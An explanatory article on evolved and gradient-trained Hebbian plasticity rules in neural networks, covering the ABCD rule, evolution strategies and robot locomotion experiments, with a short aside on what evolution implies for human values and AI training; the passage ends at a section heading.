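# Evolved and meta-learned plasticity rules in neural networks, and what they show about evolution and values

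## Two levels of optimization and what a plasticity rule is

A plastic neural network is an artificial neural network whose connections keep changing while it is in use. Its plasticity rule is the formula that determines those changes. Engineers have written many such rules by hand. Since about 1990, researchers have also used computers to search for them, either by simulated evolution or by gradient descent, the method that trains most of today's AI systems. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017) reviews the evolutionary branch of this work. It describes an early experiment from 1990 in which David Chalmers evolved a rule for networks that received a teaching signal as they learned. A fifth of the runs produced the delta rule, which engineers had already published in 1960.

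An animal inherits a nervous system that natural selection has shaped over many generations, and that nervous system then rewires itself in response to experience. Some researchers copy this arrangement to build robots that can cope with a broken leg, and others to test ideas about how learning evolved. The experiments also bear on an argument about human values and AI, because they show on a small scale what a slow optimizer builds into the agents it produces and what it leaves them to learn from experience.

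### Weights, lifetimes and generations

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, and the connections between them. Each neuron has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight, which sets how strongly one neuron raises or lowers the activation of the next. To find a neuron's activation, the computer multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds the products, and passes the sum through a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. A network that takes sensor readings as input and produces motor commands as output can control a robot, and its weights determine how the robot responds to a given reading.

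In ordinary machine learning, the weights are fixed once training ends. A plastic network has two processes, one nested inside the other. The slow process, the outer optimizer, sets whatever an agent is born with, runs the agent through a whole episode, and collects a score at the end, such as the distance a robot walked. This score is called the outer objective, or fitness when the optimizer is evolutionary. The fast process is lifetime learning, in which the plasticity rule changes the weights during the episode, often at every timestep. When the episode ends, the computer discards those changes and carries only the outer optimizer's settings over to the next episode.

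*AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) shows the division clearly. Its networks are trained to work out a hidden ranking of eight items. Each episode starts with eight new random items and the plastic weights at zero. The network compares items that are neighbors in the ranking, learns after each choice whether it was right, and updates its plastic weights. Between episodes, gradient descent adjusts everything the network inherits, including its fixed weights and how fast it learns. Because the items are new each time, the inherited settings can't contain the answer, so the outer optimizer can raise the score only by improving how the network learns a ranking. After the network had compared the neighboring pairs, Levine and colleagues froze the plastic weights and tested it on pairs it had never compared.

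The two processes can run at very different speeds. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, roughly estimates the ratio for humans in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). If a brain updates twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of natural selection. What a person learned is then lost when they die, except for what culture has passed on. In simulations the ratio is far smaller, typically hundreds or thousands of updates per life.

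### Hebbian learning and the ABCD rule

Soltoggio and colleagues write the general form of a plasticity rule as Δw = f(x, θ), where Δw is the change in one weight, x is the signals available at that moment, and θ is a list of parameters that the outer optimizer can set and that stay constant through life. A rule is local if x includes only what is present at the connection itself, mainly the activations of the two neurons it joins. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, is not local because it needs an error measured at the network's output and passed back through every layer.

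The best-known local rules descend from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly takes part in making another fire. The simplest form is Δw = η·o_i·o_j, where o_i is the activation of the sending (presynaptic) neuron, o_j is that of the receiving (postsynaptic) neuron, and η is a learning rate. The weight rises when the two activations have the same sign and falls when their signs differ.

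The version at the center of much recent work has more terms. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, used this one:

Δw = η(A·o_i·o_j + B·o_i + C·o_j + D)

In this rule, known as the ABCD rule, A weights the joint activity of the two neurons, B weights the presynaptic activity alone, C weights the postsynaptic activity alone, and D is a constant term that applies even when both neurons are silent. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) notes in its related-work section that the rule is still a common choice in studies of this kind. Four numbers would be enough, since η only rescales the other four, but a separate η lets the outer optimizer change the speed of learning at a connection without changing the balance between the terms.

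An example with invented numbers shows what the extra terms do. One connection has η = 0.5, A = 2, B = −0.4, C = 0.2 and D = −0.1, and its starting weight is 0.05. Other neurons also feed the receiving neuron, so its activation can change between steps even when the sender's does not.

| Step | o_i | o_j | A·o_i·o_j | B·o_i | C·o_j | D | Δw | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
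| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.32 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.24 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.80 | −0.32 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.66 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.42 |

At the first step the two neurons' activations have the same sign, and the weight rises. At the second they have opposite signs, and the weight falls by much more, because B and D lower it at both steps. At the third step both neurons are silent and only D changes the weight. The simple Hebbian rule, with A alone, would have added 0.40 and then subtracted 0.40, returning the weight to its starting value of 0.05. Under the full rule the weight has changed sign, so an input that used to excite the receiving neuron slightly now inhibits it. In a working network, the new weight also alters the next activation, which alters the next weight change, and this happens at thousands of connections at once.

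Nothing in the formula refers to success or failure. A connection under the ABCD rule responds to activity and to nothing else, and if the agent ends up behaving well, that is because the outer optimizer has kept coefficients under which such changes tend to help. (Three-factor rules multiply a Hebbian rule by a further signal, often one tied to reward.)

### Two kinds of outer optimizer

Najarro and Risi gave every connection its own five coefficients and started each life with new random weights. Their simulated four-legged robot's network had 12,288 connections, so they had 61,440 coefficients to find. To search for that many, they used an evolution strategy, a simple kind of evolutionary algorithm that *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) had shown to work on large networks.

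The procedure starts from one list of parameters, θ. The computer makes n copies of it and adds different random noise to each, runs every copy through a full episode, and records the scores. It then moves θ toward the copies that did well:

θ_new = θ + (α / nσ) · Σ F(θ + σε_k)·ε_k

In this formula, ε_k is the random noise for copy k, σ is the size of the noise, F is the copy's score over its episode, and α is the size of the step. The sum runs over all n copies. Suppose θ is only the coefficient B from the example, which starts at −0.4. Let σ = 0.1, and use two copies whose noise is +1 and −1. The first copy has B = −0.3 and its robot walks 12 meters. The second has B = −0.5 and its robot walks 8. The sum is 12 − 8 = 4, and with α = 0.005 the update is 0.005 / 0.2 × 4 = 0.1, so B moves to −0.3. With thousands of coefficients, the computer perturbs them all at once. Any one comparison is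 then very noisy, but over many copies the useful directions add up and the noise largely cancels.

The method is attractive for plastic networks because it treats a lifetime as a black box, so there is no need to work out which weight change, at which moment, led to a good result. Salimans and colleagues point out that in the usual reinforcement-learning methods, which add randomness to actions, the noise in the estimated gradient grows almost in proportion to the number of timesteps. When the randomness is added to the parameters instead, the noise does not depend on the length of the episode. The drawback is that each lifetime yields very little information. In the robot experiment, a generation consisted of 500 candidate sets of coefficients. Each set ran for 1,000 timesteps in each of two bodies, an intact robot and one with a damaged front leg, and the optimizer received only one number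 per set, the average distance walked.

This method only loosely resembles natural selection. It keeps a single central list of parameters, no lineages survive, and even the worst copies contribute to the update. Other evolutionary algorithms, such as NEAT, are closer to biology. NEAT keeps a varied population, recombines parents, and starts with small networks that can grow.

Evolution strategies now look suitable for very large models, though they once did not. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune all of a language model's parameters, up to eight billion of them, with only 30 perturbed copies per step. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used more than a million copies and trained a language model that computes entirely in integers, where ordinary gradients are hard to use. They also proved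 that, for a broad class of objectives, the update converges to the true gradient as the number of parameters grows, if the noise shrinks fast enough. So "evolution" in these experiments often means something close to gradient ascent by sampling, which matters when comparing them with biological evolution.

The other kind of outer optimizer computes the gradient directly. If every step of a life, including each weight change, is a smooth function of the step before it, then the whole life is one long formula, and backpropagation can find how the final error depends on each inherited number. The table above is short enough to work out by hand how A and B affect the final weight. If the activations are held constant, raising B by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the weight at each of the first two steps, so the final weight rises by 0.08. Raising A by 0.1 adds 0.02 at the first step and subtracts 0.02 at the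 second, so the final weight doesn't change. In a real network, the activations also change and the chain of dependencies is much longer, but the principle is the same.

*Differentiable plasticity* (Miconi, Clune and Stanley, 2018) used gradient descent to train plastic networks with about two million trainable parameters. Each connection has a fixed weight and a plastic part, which starts at zero in every life and then changes by a Hebbian rule. The fixed weight, a coefficient that sets how plastic the connection is, and a learning rate shared by all connections persist from one life to the next, and gradient descent changes them only between lives. The gradient provides far more information per life than a single score does, but the whole calculation must be differentiable.

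### What an outer optimizer can specify

Both kinds of optimizer can be applied to different parts of an agent. Suppose a simulated animal has to find food in one arm of a maze.

The outer optimizer might specify a behavior directly, such as turning left at the junction, which works only while the food is on the left. It might instead specify the weights of a network that turns toward the smell of food. An animal with this network can find food in either arm, but its response to a given smell never changes during its life. Or the optimizer might specify a learning rule, which determines behavior less directly. The animal may then be born with random weights and inherit a way of changing them, so its eventual behavior depends on both the rule and its experience.

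The fourth possibility is an evaluation signal, meaning whatever inside the agent marks an outcome as good or bad for the purpose of learning. An animal that inherits a liking for sweetness can learn to take whichever turn leads to sugar, including turns none of its ancestors faced. The signal can also fail, because sweetness is only a proxy for the outer objective, a quantity that tracked it under past conditions. If sweet things stop being nourishing, the animal will still learn to find them just as well.

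Actual experiments mix these. In the robot experiment, the outer optimizer set only the learning rule. The weights began at random, and the robot received no reward signal during its life. Chalmers evolved the rule but supplied the teaching signal himself. According to Soltoggio and colleagues, Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi did something closer to the reverse in 1993, evolving networks that generated their own teaching signal. The ranking networks fall in between. The experimenters provide feedback on whether a choice was right or wrong, and an inherited part of the network converts it into the signal that controls learning. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) uses standard learning rules chosen by hand and evolves the wiring with NEAT.

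The categories can also overlap. An ABCD rule with A, B and C set to zero pushes its weight steadily in one direction, whatever the agent experiences. This is formally a learning rule, but it is closer to an inherited weight that takes time to develop.

The separation also matters outside robotics, in a debate about human values. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope argues that natural selection optimized the human learning process and reward circuitry, roughly the third and fourth items here, but did not directly optimize human values, which each person learns. Alex Turner offers a reason in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022): genes can attach a reward to signals at a predictable place in the nervous system, such as those from the retina, but cannot locate a concept the brain has yet to learn. Pope concludes that people's lack of interest in spreading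 their genes is poor evidence about whether an AI system will share its training objective, because AI training adjusts the network's weights directly. He is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cites humans as a real case in which optimizing for one thing produced minds that pursue another. The evaluation signal complicates Pope's argument, since it is not obvious that an inborn liking for sweetness is part of the learning machinery rather than a value.

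## Evolving Hebbian rules for randomly initialized networks

An agent born with random weights has to develop its behavior during its lifetime, using the plasticity rule it inherited. Floreano and Urzelai evolved small robots this way in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* (2000), and twenty years later Najarro and Risi scaled the approach up to a network with more than 90,000 plastic connections. Both pairs of researchers compared their plastic networks with networks whose weights were set directly by evolution and stayed fixed during life. The plastic networks coped better with conditions that were absent during evolution, but sometimes did worse in the conditions they had evolved in.

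### Robots with four Hebbian rules

*Evolution of Adaptation Rules*, an overview from EPFL, the Swiss institute where Floreano and Urzelai worked, explains the reason for discarding inherited weights. When evolution sets the weights directly, it often finds simple solutions that rely on a constant feature of the training environment, such as the ratio between two wall lengths. These solutions fail when that feature changes. An observer usually can't tell which feature the robot relies on, so it is hard to predict which change will make it fail.

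Floreano and Urzelai tested this with a two-stage task. Their robot was a Khepera, a miniature two-wheeled robot, in a rectangular arena with a lamp at one end. The lamp stays off until the robot drives over a black patch of floor at the opposite end, below a black stripe on the wall. The robot must then reach a gray patch beneath the lamp. A life lasts 500 cycles of a tenth of a second, and the score is the fraction of those cycles that the robot spends on the gray patch while the lamp is on. A robot that never completes the sequence scores zero, and even a good one scores well below 1 because the trip takes time. A robot steered by a person scores about 0.75. The network has no access to the score or the color of the floor.

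The network has 12 neurons, each connected to every neuron including itself, for a total of 144 connections. Ten neurons receive readings of distance, ambient light and a simple camera image, and two set the speeds of the wheels. The robot inherits only five bits per neuron. One bit determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it feeds, two bits pick one of four Hebbian rules, and two bits pick a learning rate. All the connections into a neuron share its rule and rate, so 60 bits describe the whole network. The connection strengths start at small random values and change every cycle.

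With x for the sending neuron's activity, y for the receiving neuron's and w for the current strength, which stays between 0 and 1, the rules are:

- Plain Hebb: Δw = (1 − w)xy. The connection can only grow stronger.
- Postsynaptic: Δw = w(x − 1)y + (1 − w)xy. The connection also weakens when the receiver is active and the sender is not.
- Presynaptic: Δw = wx(y − 1) + (1 − w)xy. The connection also weakens when the sender is active and the receiver is not.
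- Covariance: the connection strengthens when the two activities differ by less than half their maximum, and weakens otherwise.

The second formula multiplies out to Δw = y(x − w), so whenever the receiving neuron is active, the strength moves toward the sender's current activity. The presynaptic rule becomes Δw = x(y − w) in the same way. Unlike the ABCD rule, all four rules contain w itself, which slows the change as a strength nears its limit.

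Floreano and Urzelai evolved populations of 100 robots for 200 generations and repeated the process ten times. The best plastic robots reached a fitness of about 0.6, against 0.5 for the best robots with evolved fixed weights. They passed 0.5 within 40 generations, while the fixed-weight robots took more than 100. To test whether random changes to the weights would work as well, the researchers evolved a third group with noise added to inherited weights, and its best robots scored only 0.1 to 0.2. In another experiment, each neuron could evolve either a Hebbian rule or inherited fixed weights. The share of neurons with Hebbian rules rose over the generations and ended well above the share with fixed weights.

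The comparison was not quite even, because the fixed-weight robots inherited five bits for each connection, 720 in all, and a longer genome is harder to search. The gap widened when the researchers added 20 neurons. The plastic robots did about as well as before with a genome of 160 bits, while the fitness of the fixed-weight robots dropped badly with a genome of 5,120 bits. But genome length can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment from 1996, on driving straight while avoiding obstacles, both kinds of robot had genomes of the same length, and according to EPFL the plastic robots still needed only about half as many generations.

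### What the changing weights did, and where they helped

Urzelai and Floreano, in *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses* (2001), tested what plasticity contributed by switching it off. In separate tests, they froze the connections of one of the best plastic robots at small random strengths, at full strength, and at the average strength each connection had shown during a normal run. The robot scored zero every time, so none of these fixed sets of weights could do the whole task.

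When Urzelai and Floreano recorded the connection weights during a run, most of them shifted together at three moments: when the robot began to steer toward the stripe, when it turned on the lamp, and when it reached the gray patch. They then froze the weights at each of these points and restarted the robot from the middle of the arena. With the weights from the first moment and the lamp off, it drove to the black stripe. With the weights from the second, it ignored the stripe and drove to the light when the lamp was on. The weights reflected the stage the task had reached, and the robot lost the ability to find the stripe once it no longer needed it. For this reason, Urzelai and Floreano deliberately used the word "adaptation" rather than "learning". They had no evidence that the robots acquired new skills or could pick up a different task.

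They did show that the robots could carry out the same task under changed conditions. With evolution switched off, they tested the best robot from each of the ten runs under four kinds of change:

- Darker walls. The robots had evolved among white walls. Gray and black walls reflect less infrared light, so the robot detects them later. None of the fixed-weight robots could do the task there, and many got stuck. The plastic robots scored somewhat lower than before but still succeeded.
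- A real robot instead of a simulated one. The plastic robots lost less of their score. Their main fault was circling the gray patch without coming to rest on it, whereas the fixed-weight robots hit walls or failed to approach the light.
- A different robot. The Koala is much larger, with six wheels and longer-range sensors. One plastic controller averaged 0.32 on it, while a fixed-weight controller averaged 0.07, mostly by looping around the arena and crossing the right places by chance.
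- A new layout. With the lamp and the switch in random positions, the plastic robots lost about 25% of their score and the fixed-weight robots about 65%.

The difference in loss was statistically significant in all four tests. But every test kept the same goal and cues, with a striped wall marking the switch and the light marking the place to stop. Plasticity helped the robots recover a familiar solution with unfamiliar sensors, wheels or distances, which is a smaller achievement than working out a new one.

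A network can also carry information from one moment to the next without changing its weights, through activity that circulates among its neurons. In *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*, Blynel and Floreano compared plastic networks with continuous-time recurrent networks, which rely on circulating activity. Both performed about equally well on two tasks that called for something like learning from reward, although the plastic networks did significantly better in one of the altered conditions. So some of the benefit in the light-switching task may come from having any memory at all, whether in the weights or in the activity.

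### A separate rule for every connection

Najarro and Risi described the light-switching work as the closest forerunner of their own, but noted that it was limited to four types of rule, 12 neurons and a simple navigation task. They replaced the four types with the ABCD rule and gave every connection its own coefficients. Besides the walking robot, they trained a simulated racing car, with 200 candidates in each generation. Every life begins with new random weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and the plastic connections change at every timestep. Only the evolution strategy uses the score, after the life ends. Because the weights are new each time, a set of coefficients can do well consistently only if it works from almost any random start.

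The walking robot's network takes in 28 readings and has layers of 128, 64 and 8 neurons, giving it 12,288 connections. The car's network is larger because it works from a color image of 84 by 84 pixels. Two convolutional layers process the image first, using small filters that slide across it. Each filter serves many places in the image at once, so it has no obvious sending and receiving neuron for a Hebbian rule to use. The car therefore inherits the filters' weights, which stay fixed during its life. The remaining 91,328 connections are plastic, and the car inherits 456,640 coefficients for their learning rules.

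In the racing task, a car earns points for covering new sections of a randomly generated track and loses a little with every frame. Over 100 drives, the best plastic network averaged 872 points, with a spread of 11. The best fixed-weight network, trained with the same evolution strategy, averaged 711. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning method that follows gradients, had reached 865, and a method with a special attention mechanism had reached 914. The plastic network fell just short of 900, the usual threshold for solving the task, but it drove about as well as the network trained with PPO even though it started each drive with different random weights.

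The simulated walking robot, called the Ant, only ever had damage to its right front leg during evolution. Najarro and Risi kept a third body, with a damaged left front leg, for the test.

| Body | Used in evolution | Plastic network | Fixed weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | Yes | 1,051 ± 113 | 1,604 ± 171 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 ± 116 | 1,431 ± 54 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 ± 95 | 68 ± 56 |

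The plastic robot walked about a third less far than the fixed-weight robot when intact, but more than six times as far with the unfamiliar damage. Najarro and Risi suggest that it did worse when intact because a plastic network needs some time to find good weights in every life, and because evolution may have needed more generations to tune five times as many numbers.

The result for the unfamiliar body is weaker than the table suggests. Najarro and Risi counted a body as solved if the robot moved steadily away from its starting point by at least 100 units, far less than the 1,051 units the same approach reached with the intact body. The figures describe the best solutions on each body from a single evolutionary run, and the margins show variation between repeated walks by those solutions, not between runs. Across runs, performance on the unseen body varied widely. Some plastic solutions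 coped and others didn't, and the researchers could not explain why. The number of runs is also unclear, since the paper gives it as three in one place and five in another. There was only one unseen body, and its damage mirrored damage already included during evolution. The experiment does show that evolved rules of this kind can sometimes cope with a body outside the training set, while the fixed-weight search never produced a controller that did. Najarro and Risi thought that reliable adaptation would require training on many different kinds of damage.

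### How the weights settle

To find out how quickly a working network forms, Najarro and Risi stopped the updates after different numbers of timesteps and let the robot continue with the weights it had. The robot needed only 30 to 80 updates, in a life of 1,000 timesteps, to reach weights that walked well. Evolution would favor this speed because selection was based on the distance covered over the whole life, and the robot covered less distance while its weights were poor.

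The process could also repeat after a disruption. When the researchers set a third of the weights to zero for one timestep, the robot faltered, but ten timesteps later the pattern of weights had largely returned. In another test, they held all the motor outputs at their maximum for 100 timesteps, which stopped the robot. It was walking properly again about 50 timesteps after they released the outputs. The robot also did about as well when its initial weights came from a different random distribution than the one used during evolution.

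Najarro and Risi then plotted the weights over time, reducing thousands of weights to the three directions in which they varied most. The walking robot's weights followed a looping curve. With random coefficients in place of the evolved ones, the curve had no clear structure. They describe the evolved rules as creating an attractor, a state or repeating cycle that a system moves toward from many different starting points. This explains why random initial weights do so little harm. It may also explain why evolving the initial weights along with the coefficients didn't help the walking robot. In the racing task, one of the three runs that evolved both got stuck at a score below 100.

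The rule needed more than correlation to work. Najarro and Risi tested several reduced versions of the formula on a variant of the racing task with random, unchanging image filters. The version with only A, the term for joint activity, failed, but every version with more coefficients worked.

These networks inherit more information per connection than the light-switching robots did. The robots inherited 60 bits for 144 connections, too few to describe a full set of weights, whereas Najarro and Risi's networks inherit five coefficients for each connection instead of one weight. The rules could therefore rebuild weights that evolution has in effect already chosen. The paper's reviewers raised this possibility, and a replication by Palm and colleagues is relevant to it.

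### Improving without a reward

A robot can get better at walking during its life without receiving a score for how well it walks, because evolution has already used that score, between lives, to select coefficients that move the weights from random values to useful ones. During its life, the robot needs only sensory activity to trigger those changes.

In a simple invented example, one sensor always reads 1 and feeds one motor neuron, so the motor's activity equals the weight of the connection. Suppose the robot walks best when this activity is 0.6. Evolution might then produce an ABCD rule with A = 0, B = 0.6, C = −1, D = 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, which makes the weight change 0.5 × (0.6 − motor activity). If the weight starts at −0.1, it moves to 0.25, 0.43, 0.51 and 0.56 over four updates. If it starts at +0.1, it moves to 0.35, 0.48, 0.54 and 0.57. Each update halves the remaining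 distance to 0.6, so the robot improves from either start without receiving any reward.

The same rule can adjust to some kinds of damage. Suppose that a broken leg changes a second sensor, which now subtracts 0.2 from the motor's activity. The rule raises the weight to 0.8, which brings the motor back to 0.6. The damaged robot ends up with a different weight from the intact one because the injury changed the activity that the rule responds to. But if the injured body needed a motor activity of 0.9 to walk well, the rule would still bring it back to 0.6, because nothing in the robot detects that the old target no longer works.

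Real networks have thousands of these connections, and they interact through the body. The weights determine the movement, the movement changes the sensor readings, and the readings change the weights. Urzelai and Floreano describe evolution as selecting rules that bring this loop to a good attractor as fast as possible and keep it there.

Even without a reward, the network still gets information about how it is doing. The walking robot's readings include its position and velocity, which vary with its progress, and the light-switching robot can sense whether the lamp is on. No part of either network marks these readings as good or bad, but an evolved rule can make the weights respond to them in a way that usually helps. How well this works outside the training conditions depends on whether the readings still relate to success as they did during evolution.

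### Plastic controllers for legged robots since 2025

The ABCD rule does not limit how large weights can grow. In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, a 2026 study in which Floreano took part, the weights of a simulated runner grew without limit under the plain rule. The remedy, which earlier researchers had also used, is to divide all the weights in a layer by the one largest in magnitude after each update, which keeps them between −1 and 1. As a result, a weight can shrink simply because another has grown. The study's networks also update their weights less often than they act, and they apply the rule to activity averaged over several timesteps.

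The researchers evolved small plastic networks, with one hidden layer of 16 neurons, to control four standard simulated bodies. They compared these with evolved fixed-weight networks that had about the same number of evolved parameters, and so could have as many as 80 neurons. They also compared them with an evolved recurrent network, which has fixed weights but keeps a memory in its activity, and with networks trained with PPO. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

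| Controller | Swimmer | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plastic, plain ABCD rule | 360 | 2,466 | 3,370 | 3,033 |
| Plastic, rescaled weights | 364 | 3,713 | 6,385 | 4,533 |
| Plastic, rescaled, slower and averaged | 364 | 4,100 | 7,394 | 4,047 |
| Evolved fixed weights | 362 | 4,186 | 3,169 | 4,311 |
| Evolved recurrent network | 364 | 3,677 | 4,455 | 4,066 |
| PPO, 16 hidden neurons | 134 | 2,641 | 3,723 | 4,023 |
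| PPO, two layers of 64 | 136 | 4,069 | 9,645 | 7,948 |

Rescaling made the biggest difference, nearly doubling the score on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The best plastic version scored more than twice as much there as the evolved fixed-weight network and well above the recurrent one, so simply having more parameters or a memory doesn't explain the gain. Plasticity had little or no advantage on Hopper and Walker2d. PPO with its usual larger network scored far higher on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but the comparison is loose because the training method and network size both differ.

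The timing of the updates affected how the weights changed during life. When the rescaled networks updated at every step, their weights usually oscillated at the same frequencies as the leg movements. If the researchers paused the updates, the runner could no longer move properly. In *Evolving Hebbian Learning Rules in Voxel-based Soft Robots*, Ferigo, Iacca and colleagues (2022) had evolved a rule for every connection in simulated robots made of elastic cubes, and the robots' weights also oscillated with rescaling. In such networks, the changing weights help generate the rhythm of the gait. They seem to play a different role in Najarro and Risi's freezing test, where the robot could stop updating after a few dozen steps and continue to walk.

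Slower updates and longer averaging made the weights more likely to settle. With 20 updates a second and no averaging, they settled in 21% of trials; averaging over 20 timesteps raised this to 93%. Pausing the updates in a settled network had little effect on its running. The researchers also hung a 50-kilogram object in the path of one such runner, which had not evolved with this obstacle. The collision slowed the runner and set off a burst of weight changes. The runner then recovered its gait, and the weights returned almost exactly to their earlier values, so the network kept no lasting trace of the collision.

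In another test in the same study, the researchers evolved three sets of coefficients, for running at 2, 4 and 6 meters per second, and swapped one set for another in the middle of a run. After each swap, the weights moved to a new resting point and the runner changed its speed accordingly. The inherited rule therefore determined the running speed, and the runner's experience brought the weights to the resting point set by that rule.

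The 2026 study also ran a stricter version of Najarro and Risi's damage experiment, using a newer version of the Ant and shortening one of its shins to simulate damage. The plastic networks evolved on three bodies, one intact and one with damage to each front leg, and were then tested on two new bodies with damage to a rear leg. The researchers ran evolution 15 times for each version of the plastic network and tested each result 30 times on every body. PPO did significantly better on the three familiar bodies, while the plastic networks did better on the two unfamiliar ones. This is the same pattern as in 2020, but based on averages across many runs rather than the best solutions from one. However, the 2026 study compared the plastic networks with PPO rather than with an evolved fixed-weight network, so some of the difference may come from the training method. The plastic networks also had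 six billion timesteps of simulated practice, compared with one billion for PPO.

Results were more modest on a simulated Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot about the size of a dog. The researchers evolved controllers for it at target speeds of 1, 1.5 and 2 meters per second. Stable walking emerged in 22 of 30 runs with updates at every step, and in 25 of 30 with slower updates and averaging. In nine of those 25 controllers the weights became constant, and in the other 16 they kept cycling. The study did not damage this robot or compare its plastic controllers with fixed-weight ones, so it shows that the method works on a more complex body, but not that plasticity gives an advantage there.

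Since 2020, the evidence has become firmer that Hebbian networks perform better on unfamiliar bodies and that conventionally trained controllers walk better on the bodies they were trained for. Both findings concern walking and running, which require a steady rhythm. The 2026 study leaves open how its networks would perform at navigation, handling objects and crossing rough terrain, and how they would behave on real hardware. *Neural Hebbian Plastic Control Network for Adaptive Locomotion* (Haomachai, Charakorn and Manoonpong, 2025) notes that earlier plastic controllers had already adapted to unfamiliar damage on physical legged robots, but that it was still unclear whether such controllers learn to coordinate their legs or only encode a particular path for each joint. Its experiment swaps legs between the left and right sides of the body to distinguish these possibilities, since a path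 stored for one joint need not suit the leg that takes its place.

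## Whether an evolved rule learns or stores weights

In Najarro and Risi's 2020 NeurIPS paper, a walking robot inherits a separate learning rule for each of its 12,288 connections. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference asked whether the weights simply settle into the same steady state from any random start. If they do, the reviewer wrote, the rules are "essentially encoding weights". The robot would then inherit a finished controller stored as learning rules, and its first few dozen timesteps would only convert those rules into weights.

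Another reviewer doubted the evidence for adaptation. In the draft under review, Najarro and Risi had evolved the networks on all three bodies, including both damaged ones, so no test involved an unfamiliar body. The reviewer also pointed out that the plastic networks had five times as many evolved numbers as the fixed-weight ones, and suggested an experiment in which the neurons of a layer share their rules. For the published version, Najarro and Risi kept one damaged body out of evolution, the one on which the plastic robot walked much farther than the fixed-weight robot. They did not include an experiment with shared rules. The summary of the reviews still called for a study of why the method works.

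The result on the unfamiliar body weakens the objection but does not refute it. If a rule always leads a network to the same weights, the network behaves like a fixed-weight network once it reaches them. But some fixed weights tolerate a changed body better than others, and a search over learning rules may happen to find the more tolerant ones. Telling learning from storage requires comparing the weights that the same rules produce in different circumstances. Rules that store weights produce the same ones whatever the network experiences, while rules that learn produce different weights suited to each set of circumstances.

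### How a rule can store a weight

Suppose evolution sets A, B and C to zero for some connection. The ABCD rule then adds ηD to the weight at every step, so after T steps the weight is

w_T = w_0 + TηD

If ηD = 0.01 and T = 80, which is about the longest the walking robot needed to reach good weights, the drift is 0.8. The weight starts at a random value between −0.1 and 0.1, so it ends up between 0.7 and 0.9, whatever the robot has sensed. On another connection, ηD = −0.005 produces a weight between −0.5 and −0.3. With a separate ηD for each connection, evolution can specify any pattern of weights to within 0.1.

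Because the drift never stops, the weights in this example would be near 10 and −5 after a life of 1,000 steps. Their proportions would hardly change, but many neurons' outputs would be close to −1 or 1 most of the time. Najarro and Risi let the walking robot's weights grow without limit but kept the racing car's weights between −1 and 1. Rescaling by the largest weight in the layer makes storage more exact, because constant drift then brings each weight to its ηD divided by the largest ηD in the layer, and the effect of the random starting weights fades.

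Without rescaling, constant drift outweighs the random initial weights but never erases them. Rules with a forgetting term do, as *A mathematical analysis of the effects of Hebbian learning rules* (2007) proves for a class of recurrent networks. In these networks, each update multiplies the old weight by a factor λ below 1, so the influence of the initial weights fades exponentially. With λ = 0.95, less than 0.002 of a starting weight of 0.1 remains after 80 updates. The ABCD rule has no forgetting term, but a negative C can have a similar effect, as with the motor neuron whose activity always returned to 0.6. Such a rule stores a target for activity instead of a weight, and the weight can still vary with the neuron's other inputs.

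Evolution could have found a rule that stores weights, but this doesn't show that it did. Still, walking well from random starting weights is not evidence of learning. Storing weights might even make a robot more robust, because constant drift leaves a random error of up to 0.1 in every weight. The errors differ from one life to the next, so the evolved weights have to work even when all of them are slightly wrong.

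### What the robots' weights do

Najarro and Risi set a third of a robot's weights to zero for one timestep, and the old pattern largely returned within ten. Constant drift explains this recovery poorly, because if drift had built up a weight over 300 steps, ten more steps would restore only a thirtieth of it. The evolved rules must therefore respond to activity in some way. But a rule that pulls each weight back to a preset value would pass the same test, so the recovery excludes only constant drift, the crudest form of storage.

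The clearest case of something like storage is in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*. With slow updates and averaged activity, the simulated runner's weights returned to their previous configuration after a collision. Such a runner needs its learning rule only to reach that configuration and to return to it after a disturbance.

The runners that updated at every step, whose weights oscillated with the legs, are harder to classify. The researchers concluded that in this setting evolution "tunes a co-dynamic system rather than creating a metalearning mechanism". The oscillating weights work much like the circulating activity in a recurrent network, so neither "stored weights" nor "learned weights" describes them well.

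In the study's damage experiment, the weights ended up oscillating in every run, even with slow, averaged updates. The researchers suggest that the oscillation may help the robot adapt. So the plastic networks that coped best with unfamiliar bodies were not holding fixed weights. However, they may not have learned anything about the damage. An inherited rhythm that sensor readings can shift might adjust to a shorter leg without any lasting change.

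### Merging 12,288 rules into 384

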